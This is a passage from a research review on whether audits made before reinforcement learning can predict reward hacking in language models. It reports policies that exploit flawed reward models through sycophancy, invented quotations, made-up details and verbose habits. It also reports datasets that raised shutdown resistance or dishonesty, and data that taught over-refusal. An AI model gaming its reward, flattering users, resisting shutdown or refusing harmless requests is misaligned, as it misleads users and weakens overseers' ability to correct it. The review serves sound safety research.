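On open-ended questions, the policy with the strongest penalty was wrong much more often and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also became less reliable as a sign of which answers were correct. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the base policy on accuracy and confidence, so RL alone doesn't explain the change. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

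The experiment gives stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than it gives for the mechanism. The difference between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 extra points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty removed hedging, which uses tokens and which reward models tend to score as a lack of confidence. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward model's scores depended on confidence in these runs, or whether the policies refused more questions. The results at the highest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29% to 52%, and the changes at the middle setting were mostly within the noise. All twelve runs used the same base policy, reward model and training prompts.

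They also tested published corrections. One, by Huang and colleagues, estimates the part of a reward model's score that response length predicts and subtracts it. Across five reward models, with responses to many prompts pooled, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N and RL choose among responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, three of the four newer reward models favored short answers, and their length bias was stronger than before. On a set of grade-school math problems, the correction lowered best-of-64 accuracy by 3.6 points for one reward model.

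An auditor could have found this failure before RL by computing the correlation separately for each prompt, so it doesn't really support the view that developers have to wait. The pooled correlation was accurate, but it measured something that optimization doesn't act on.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the reviewers' own tests. Another 12 reported better quality after optimization but didn't track whether other biases had shifted. The remaining 13 didn't provide enough evidence to tell whether quality had improved. This group includes Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty, because they measured only sycophancy in the selected responses. None of the 30 reported enough to show that a correction had improved quality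 without shifting other biases. This reflects common research practice more than how often corrections fail, since a method can work even if its inventors didn't collect all the evidence.

### How far the negative results reach

The theorems show that bad outcomes are possible under certain conditions, but not how likely they are. Fluri and colleagues count a data distribution as unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Real reward models are neural networks that generalize from similar text, so they can't assign just any score to a rare response. A model that has learned to penalize harmful answers in English, for example, will often penalize them in an odd style as well. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice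 come from error-regret mismatch. He concludes that the results are weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes uses.

Lamparth and colleagues' theorem is likewise about what can happen. They also prove that comparing responses from two optimized policies, one trained with the correction and one without, is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. The comparison must cover true quality and every other unwanted feature on a list drawn up in advance. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly these measurements. In practice, they recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two base policies from different model families.

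The positive result has two practical limits. Somebody has to measure true quality on the optimized responses, and the certificate covers only the listed features. If the policy moves toward an exploit nobody has thought of, the comparison can still show no problem on any listed feature, although a good measure of quality may reveal that something went wrong.

It also allows checking before RL, because Lamparth and colleagues accept best-of-N as a way to produce the optimized responses. A few dozen responses to the same prompt will usually vary in common features such as length and hedging, so best-of-N can expose a trade-off between them, but not an exploit that appears once in a million responses.

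Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a way to reach rarer failures before the final run. They consider a developer who has a cheap but flawed judge, such as a language model, and can afford a small number of expert labels to repair it. They prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error

Regret here is the loss in the KL-penalized goal under the true reward. The variance is over the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. The coverage factor compares a response's probability after optimization with its probability in that distribution. It is the largest such ratio for any response under any policy between the one the repaired judge produces and the ideal one. In the one-in-a-million example, if the developer labeled base responses, the coverage factor would be at least 766,000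 as long as the judge's error remained. The factor shrinks if the developer draws responses from a distribution closer to what optimization will produce.

The researchers therefore start from a policy optimized against the flawed judge and give extra weight to its rarer responses. They call the result the envelope distribution. In one experiment, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after ideal training at β = 4. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on base responses left the error rate above 33%, because about 97% of those labels went to answers that were already right. Using 256 labels on responses from the envelope distribution instead lowered the error rate to 2.1%.

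That experiment computed the effect of training exactly instead of running RL, and Shapira and colleagues' probe could have found the same failure with less effort by instructing the model to support the user. Optimized responses have a clearer advantage when developers don't know which instruction to give.

A second experiment comes closer to that situation. Dandapanthula and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Their judge scored how complete each note was, and it gave too much credit to notes with vital signs that nobody had mentioned. In the untrained model, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. The researchers had another model rewrite the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes, and then trained against the new rubric. That share rose to 19.8% when the eight notes came from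 the base model and fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A language model labeled the notes in place of physicians, so the exact rates may not carry over to real clinical review.

The theory behind the envelope assumes that the judge is fairly close to the truth, which a developer usually can't verify. Getting the eight useful notes also required first optimizing a policy against the flawed judge. The method therefore catches the problem before the main run, but only after a trial round of optimization, which a static audit doesn't include.

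## Whether an audit can find a behavior nobody has named

The sycophancy probe works only because its designers knew which behavior to look for. Developers have a list of such behaviors from earlier models, but a new reward signal may favor one that isn't on the list. Each method below needs less guidance about what to look for than the one before it.

### Testing a list of suspects

The most guided method tests one suspected feature at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, for example by padding a short answer with redundant phrases. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as polish, they had the model rewrite each exaggerated answer back into a plain one, then compared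 the two rewrites instead of comparing the exaggerated answer with the original.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human choice. Four open reward models, all trained on the same preference dataset, then scored the pairs. On average, their scores differed from the human choice on 39.4% of pairs, a poor result given that random guessing would differ on about half. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was above 50%.

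The comparison with people matters because a strong preference isn't always a flaw. The reward models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. By contrast, three commercial language models used as judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. A developer would want to know this before using such a judge as the reward signal in RL.

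Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of two responses used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, an imbalance that an auditor reading the data could easily dismiss. But the reward models had learned to rely on such features much more than people do. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated with being chosen at +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for humans on the same test pairs. This suggests that an auditor reading the data can underestimate what a reward model has learned from it, though it doesn't prove that the imbalance in the data caused the preference.

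The researchers then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, mostly because the models disagreed less about jargon and vagueness. Disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did and the retraining widened that gap.

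Testing for known biases is still worthwhile. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that preferences for length, overconfidence and sycophancy persist in five high-quality reward models. It also found preferences for certain answer positions and for the styles of particular models.

Matched pairs can still miss an exploit, because they isolate one feature while optimization acts on whole responses. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), four reward models gave lower average scores to responses containing a certain keyword than to otherwise similar responses without it. In best-of-N sampling, the same reward models scored responses with the keyword higher, because the policy's responses with the keyword were also better written. An auditor should therefore also compute the reward gap between the base policy's own responses with and without the feature, without matching them.

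### Searching a reward model for unlisted biases

A language model can also propose possible biases to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that starts from sampled responses and their rewards. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model scores responses higher with it, but a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers them without it.

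The search was run on Skywork-V2-8B, which led a popular benchmark for reward models at the time, and covered 20 topics such as conspiracy theories and everyday how-to questions. For each topic, a language model proposed features that seemed more common in high-scoring responses. Other models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature. The search kept the features that best combined high reward with low approval from the judge, generated variations on them, and tested again.

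The surviving candidates then had to pass a check on new prompts with three different rewriting models, a statistical correction for the number of candidates, and a manual review. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

Some of the confirmed biases are clearly bad. When users asked about events that never happened, the reward model favored responses with an unsourced quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader problem and tested made-up details in general. Made-up details raised the reward by about 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the responses containing them in only 16% of pairs. If every response gained that much, ideal training at β = 1 would multiply the odds of made-up details by about 12.

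Some of the ten may not be flaws. The list includes suggesting a mental health professional to someone whose belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and adding a short checklist for reporting unethical behavior to the police. The judge preferred responses without these additions, but a developer might want them. The search finds disagreements between a reward model and a judge, so it can't detect a bad feature that both favor.

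The strangest confirmed bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search started from a typo in one sampled response and moved on to repeated words, then extra spacing, then triple spaces. The previous section argued that RL can also reach rare exploits in steps, but RL would not have been rewarded for following this path, because the reward model penalized typos and repeated words. The search kept those candidates because the judge rated them so poorly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text is so far from what the base policy writes. An audit like this can therefore report biases that RL never reaches, and it may miss exploits that RL reaches by a different route.

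The researchers also tested how much their search misses. They added artificial rewards for openings such as "Sure", for section headers and for bullet lists, then checked whether the first step proposed the right feature. It often did, even when other influences on the reward were much stronger, but it did worse when almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. This is weak evidence about subtler biases, since all three features are easy to see and each condition had ten attempts.

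An audit that averages over many topics can also miss a bias that is strong in one of them. Skywork-V2-8B had no preference for lists on a broad mixture of prompts, but on how-to questions a list added 2.3 points.

Other automated searches find possible failures without a preset list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases from just 50 scored pairs, including preferences for prestigious-sounding language and for numerical statements of uncertainty. Retraining on data built around the six made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues on two benchmarks. *BiasScope* (2026) tests language models used as judges. It alters responses using known biases, has the judge explain its mistaken verdicts, and gives those explanations to another model that looks for new biases. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model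 itself to guide a search for responses it misjudges. These searches define failures differently, so the number of biases each one finds is a poor guide to which works best.

### Auditing the feedback data

Auditors can also examine the preference pairs before anyone fits a reward model to them. One option is to make every label traceable. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fill in a form for each prompt and response. The model recorded the topic and answered nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn the form into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts determines which response is preferred. Anyone can recompute a label and see which entries produced it.

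This makes systematic errors easier to find. On 200 prompts that six people had also classified, the model's answer to the question about step-by-step instructions matched the most common human answer 76% of the time. In all 43 errors, the model marked a request as asking for steps when people had not. The rules call for refusing such requests on sensitive topics, so these errors could teach a policy to refuse too much. Lyu and Rahmani did not measure how often the errors changed a label.

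They then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 465 of these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Across five runs, the trained model refused an average of 41% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and 85% of toxic requests. These rates alone can't show whether the errors in the forms affected the policy. Most of the pairs favored a helpful answer over an unjustified refusal.

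A traceable label can still be wrong. When the same Llama model judged the pairs directly, with the rules described in words, it reversed 93 of 443 labels. The records show how each label came about, but deciding which of the two labels is right still takes a person or some other outside check. The form also covers only the questions its designers thought to include.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input using a few features from a list it learns itself. It took as input the difference between the two responses in a pair and learned 32 features per dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A language model then named each feature from examples, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, with length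 held constant.

Refusing a request had the largest effect found in data from Chatbot Arena, lowering a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In many of the pairs with a refusal, one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other complied, and users chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on this data picked the right response on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. After the researchers flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the benchmark's other questions.

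This is probably the best example of an open-ended audit finding a serious problem before RL. Other researchers had already noticed that training on Chatbot Arena data made models less safe, but this method found the problem without anyone specifying it in advance, and also identified which pairs to fix. The researchers did not train a policy against the repaired reward model, so the evidence is limited to the reward model itself.

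The method can only find preferences for features that differ between the two responses in a pair. If both responses in every pair contain the same flaw, the labels contain no preference about it, but the reward model will still score responses that lack the flaw or have a worse one. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their text representation is unlikely to capture correctness. A preference for confident but false answers to factual questions would therefore be hard to find this way. On average, the named features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting human choices, so much of what raters reward remains unnamed.

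### Contradictions are easier to find than slants

An audit can also look for faulty labels without describing any features. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) did this for HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset mentioned earlier. The method approximates the Shapley value, which credits each member of a group with its average contribution to the group's result.

For each of the 160,800 preference pairs, the method found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which response the rater had preferred, and measured how the prediction changed when the model was also shown one of the similar pairs with its label. If the similar pairs' labels make the model rate the recorded choice as much less likely, that choice probably contradicts them. Scoring the whole dataset took 9.7 GPU hours.

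The researchers flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores in either direction and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare each one with the neighbor that contradicted it most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons, which yielded 3,873 flawed records. In some, raters had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Filters that score each record by itself missed more than 99% of the flagged records whose labels looked ordinary until the model compared them with their neighbors.

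Gemini also judged 14.9% of randomly chosen records faulty when it compared them with their most contradictory neighbors. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, Gemini would call about 24,000 records faulty, and the audit still found only roughly a sixth of them. The verdicts are also uncertain, since three models from different companies all agreed on just 48% of the flagged pairs they judged in the test data.

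Repairing the flagged training records had a modest effect. The model trained with DPO on the original data agreed with 68.5% of the held-out labels, and the one trained on the repaired data agreed with 69.0%. Even without the repair, the model had not learned many of the bad labels. It ranked the responses as labeled in only 41% of the confirmed contradictions, compared with 71% of the clean pairs.

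This audit detects labels that disagree with similar labels, so it can miss a bias that many labels share. If raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, labels on similar pairs would agree, and the audit would flag few of them.

### Predicting side effects from data alone

Training can also change how a model behaves on prompts unrelated to the training data. Most research on predicting such side effects concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of responses. The best-known example is a model that became broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that a dataset of business skills Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to make the model more dishonest.

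In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects from a model's internal activations. They built datasets that make a model favor a particular animal, place or politician, then removed any text that seemed related to the target. Neither keyword search nor GPT-4o detected the hidden preference.

Their own method runs the training examples through the model before fine-tuning and averages the activations at each layer. It then adds this average, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the model's activations while the model answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If the training data carries a hidden preference, the answers should shift toward it. The results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model were mixed:

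| Target | Chosen before fine-tuning | Chosen after fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The prediction was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Even the close predictions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who doesn't yet know the outcome couldn't choose the strength this way, and the choice matters a lot. In one series of tests for Reagan, raising the strength from 2 to 3 lowered the prediction from about 20% to 12% or less, as the model's output began to break down. The method also needs a named target, since someone has to think of asking about politicians.

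Ye and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale, using automated searches to create 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each. Every dataset made a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as recommending drunk driving or resisting shutdown. Many looked like ordinary training data. One contained everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, yet the model trained on it apologized repeatedly when criticized.

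Machine learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviors each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time. But random guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviors and any of these counted as correct. About two-thirds of the datasets increased resistance to shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have done slightly better than the participants.

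A stricter score counts only the behavior that each dataset was designed to cause. On this score, the participants were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 was right 57% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. People can barely do this task, but a frontier model can do it fairly well when given a list to choose from.

Auditors without a list also had some success. Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and named four possible side effects. None of the four matched the actual side effect in 19% of the full collection, but in the rest at least one was correct or close. A developer would still have to test every guess.

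These figures don't show how often ordinary data has hidden side effects, or how often auditors would miss them. The main search methods selected for datasets whose side effects were hard to spot, so this is a tough test. But many of the effects were small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training.

The side effects seem to come largely from the data. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested. The share fell to 53% for datasets that no multiple-choice auditor predicted correctly, so the effects that are hardest to predict also depend more on the model.

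### What carries over to RL

In supervised fine-tuning, an auditor can read every response the model will learn from. RL has no such dataset at the start, because the policy generates its own training text. Predicting a side effect of RL therefore means predicting which responses training will reinforce, and then what else will change as a result. The reweighting formula helps with the first prediction but not the second, because it treats each prompt separately. An auditor can't use it to predict how rewarding a habit on coding questions will affect medical advice.

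The research on fixed data applies to the reward model, which developers also fit to a fixed dataset. An auditor could guess what preferences the reward model will learn beyond those in its training pairs, then test the guesses on the finished model with little effort. For the policy, an auditor could sample best-of-N winners from the base policy to approximate what RL will reinforce early on, then ask a frontier model what side effects to expect. None of these studies tested this method for the policy, and the sample would become less representative as the policy changed.

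Open-ended audits are already useful for finding new targets. Once a search has found a preference for invented quotations, for example, auditors can measure its reward gap and base rate as they would for sycophancy. The searches work best when a feature varies among the available responses and the judge rates it as bad. They are much less reliable for features that rarely appear before RL, or that the judge and the reward model both rate highly. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. The search of Skywork-V2-8B produced no candidates in 13 of its 20 topics, and nobody knows how many of those were free of bias.

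## Whether reward-model test scores predict the trained model

Developers most often check a reward model by looking up its accuracy on a benchmark, which is simpler than searching for biases. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for which someone has already chosen the best response. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores that response highest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them. In the first five domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Testing a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes.

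Testing whether these scores predict the quality of the trained policy takes much more compute, because researchers must train a separate copy of one base policy against each of many reward models. They then measure how good the resulting policies are and correlate that with the benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 means that quality rises in a straight line with the score, and 0 means that there is no linear trend.

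### Best-of-N and RL give different answers

Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-N sampling. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, and used each of 113 reward models to select the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses on seven tasks, so the benchmark is a good guide for choosing a reward model for best-of-N.

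They then trained the same model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The base policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's own line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 from the same line, deliberately made bad with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
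| 2 from the same line, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 from a different line | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

In the first group, the reward model's benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. Eight of the nine reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5, and the one that scored 55.5 produced the best policy. The ninth scored 49.8, and its policy still scored 60.2. The correlation within the group is about −0.26, which nine runs are too few to distinguish from zero.

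The benchmark did identify the broken reward models. Across all 17 runs, the correlation is about 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model, which nearly always preferred a wrong response. A high correlation may therefore show only that a benchmark can identify reward models that no developer would use.

### When the reward model comes from a different line

Malik and colleagues call a reward model on-policy if its developers built it from the same line of models as the policy. (The term more often describes training on responses that the policy wrote.) The three reward models in the last row were developed from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and Llama Instruct started from the same Llama model, but different developers trained them further in different ways.

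These three had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and also picked the best responses in best-of-N. Yet training against them with PPO improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for the first group. Weakening the KL penalty, from β = 20 to about 31, didn't close the gap.

The cause of the poor training results is unknown. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from the model they were built on, but did not test whether this explains the results. Three reward models and one policy are too few to establish a general rule. Malik and colleagues recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to build a reward model from one's own model, instead of downloading the finished one.

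A benchmark score contains no information about the policy, so it couldn't have revealed this mismatch. The earlier proof that audit scores can miss problems also relies on the scores leaving out the policy. The failure of best-of-N is more worrying for static audits, because that test did use the policy's own responses and still ranked the wrong reward models first.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs in which both responses are good but only one meets a particular user's needs. The researchers used six reward models to train a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, without a KL penalty, and had a larger model rate from 0 to 1 how well its responses met those needs. The untrained model averaged 0.136. Best-of-16 raised this score with every reward model, but PPO lowered it with two of them. With the largest InternLM2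 reward model, best-of-16 scored 0.179 and PPO scored 0.077.

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The benchmark ranked the best reward model for PPO first, but the one it ranked last, with about 54% accuracy where guessing gives 50%, produced the second-best policy. Older personalized benchmarks did worse, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance.

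### Some mistakes matter more than others

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some wrong rankings harm RL training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some are harmless and a few help. Suppose the best response to a prompt deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre response deserves 0.8, and all others deserve −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one, early training mostly reinforces the mediocre response, and the policy can get stuck on it for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would be less accurate, but the policy would reach the best response sooner.

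In one study, researchers trained four small policies against 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's test accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers then stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scored below the policy's average, because training tends to make such responses rarer anyway. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlation still didn't reach 0.4.

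Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong rewards have little effect on training if the base policy hardly ever writes the responses that receive them. The theorem covers a fixed amount of training, and for longer runs the responses must be exponentially rarer. It therefore doesn't rule out an exploit that a long run reaches in steps, and doesn't contradict the earlier argument about rare exploits.

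Averaging over domains can also hide important mistakes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy on each set with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the trained models from Chatbot Arena users. Scores on the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, correlated negatively with the votes. Accuracy on a large set of human preferences predicted the votes much better. The correlation was highest, at about 0.80, when the researchers used each reward model's score in its weakest domains instead of its average.

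Frick and colleagues suggest that a reward model's weakest domain matters most, because a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. This is plausible, but their experiment is a poor test of it because DPO trained each policy on a fixed set of responses, which gave it little opportunity to discover exploits. A developer comparing reward models should still look at the scores for each domain, since doing so requires nothing extra.

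In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made the test harder by having the same model write the right and wrong responses, often with only a small error separating them. They reported a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' test scores and the results of PPO training, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. But they had only four reward models. Their p-value of 0.07 implies about twelve data points, so they apparently counted each reward model once for each type of task, which makes the evidence weaker than the p-value suggests.

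### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasons before naming the better response, so an auditor can check the reasons too. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, where they scored 74.1% and 74.7%. When the researchers trained a policy against each model, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the quality of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

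The two models differed in how often their reasons matched people's. When someone says their presentation went badly, a reward model might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it used bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro summarize the human comments on each pair of replies and check whether the reward model's reasons matched. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In a small check of 53 cases, Gemini's judgments agreed well with people's.

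They then computed a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Across the reward models they tested, label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.366, and fidelity correlated with it at 0.947. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

This result is promising, but it depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the other six reward models, the correlation on HelpSteer3 rises to about 0.81 for accuracy and falls to about 0.90 for fidelity. Accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide except for RRM-32B, where training went badly wrong. Fidelity still looks like the better check because developers most need to catch such failures, though one collapse is thin evidence. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of the reward models specifically to give matching reasons. An ordinary reward model outputs only a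 number, so an auditor can't check its fidelity.

### Overall quality and particular behaviors

Almost all of these results concern overall quality, which the researchers measured with averages over many tasks, user votes or a general judge. These measures can hide specific problems, because a policy can improve overall while becoming more sycophantic or more likely to invent facts. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, one reward model trained to give matching reasons raised the policy's average from 53.9 to 59.7, but the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

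A high benchmark score doesn't rule out a specific flaw either. The reward model Skywork-V2-8B had the highest score on RewardBench 2, at 84.1%, and scored 84.6% for factual accuracy. But an automated search found that it had a preference for invented quotations.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a better RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

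Two studies come closer to answering the second question by using a test aimed at the trait being predicted. Liu and colleagues wrote a short, a detailed and a formatted version of each response, then measured how often a reward model chose a correct answer over a wrong one written in a more elaborate style. The best reward model overall did so 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Among the four reward models used for PPO, those that did better on this test in the chat domain produced policies whose ratings depended less on style.

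*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies with GRPO. The reward models' scores on a benchmark of cultural knowledge and values explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' performance on cultural tasks, while scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. This suggests that a test works better when it measures the same thing the developer wants to predict, but it is only indirect evidence about unwanted behaviors because cultural awareness is a desired ability.

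Even an accuracy score that tests the right comparisons leaves out the size of the reward differences. Suppose a reward model scores a short correct answer 0.1 points above a long wrong one on 90% of prompts, and scores the long wrong one 3 points higher on the rest. Its accuracy is 90%. If 10% of the base policy's answers to every prompt are long and wrong and the others are short and correct, optimal training with a KL penalty of β = 1 raises the share of long wrong answers to about 69% on the misjudged prompts and lowers it to about 9% on the others. Overall, long wrong answers increase from 10% to about 15%. An auditor could have predicted this increase from the same reward scores by computing the reward gap and the base rate of long wrong answers for each prompt.

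## Where exploits come from in actual training runs

Developers usually find an exploit in a policy that has already been through RL. By then it is hard to tell whether the exploit first appeared during RL or was there from the start and only became more common. A static audit can find an exploit only if some trace of it exists before RL in the reward signal, the data used to prepare the policy, or the base policy's responses. Several recent studies recorded their training runs in enough detail to look for such traces.

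### Exploits in counseling replies and short stories

Baldo and colleagues, whose counseling run ended with a rising reward and a falling benchmark score, also built a method for catching exploits as they appear. They call it Dynalize. It adds penalties to the reward while RL is running:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards. Labels show which of them training is reinforcing.
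2. The model looks for flaws that the high-scoring responses share. It adds at most one new penalty each time, in the form of a short description that a judge can check on a single response.
3. A smaller model checks every new response against the active penalties, and each match subtracts half a point from the reward.
4. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

Over 200 steps, the large model reads only about 1,300 of the policy's 100,000 responses.

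The researchers tried this on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. For counseling, they used a proprietary reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. In the outside benchmark, the policy held ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, and a judge rated the conversations from 1 to 6. For creative writing, they used an open reward model fitted to human preferences between stories, and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

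| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize reduced the decline in both tasks but didn't eliminate it. The policies trained without penalties declined more but got higher scores from the reward model, so the extra reward did not reflect better responses. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counseling benchmark, which could have favored Dynalize, but two other judges found differences at least as large.

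The counseling run produced 20 penalties for habits such as asking several questions at once, repeating the client's words at length, and explaining the science behind an exercise when nobody had asked. Without penalties, over 90% of the final policy's replies showed at least one of these habits, and the average reply showed more than four.

That average had almost tripled during training, so the starting model's replies already averaged about one and a half of the habits each. Someone reading those replies before RL could have noticed many of the habits and measured a reward gap for each. The first penalty also came after five steps, when the policy had probably changed very little.

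Other patterns were much harder to see in advance. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the run that produced the "galactic" stories, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model didn't score the reasoning.

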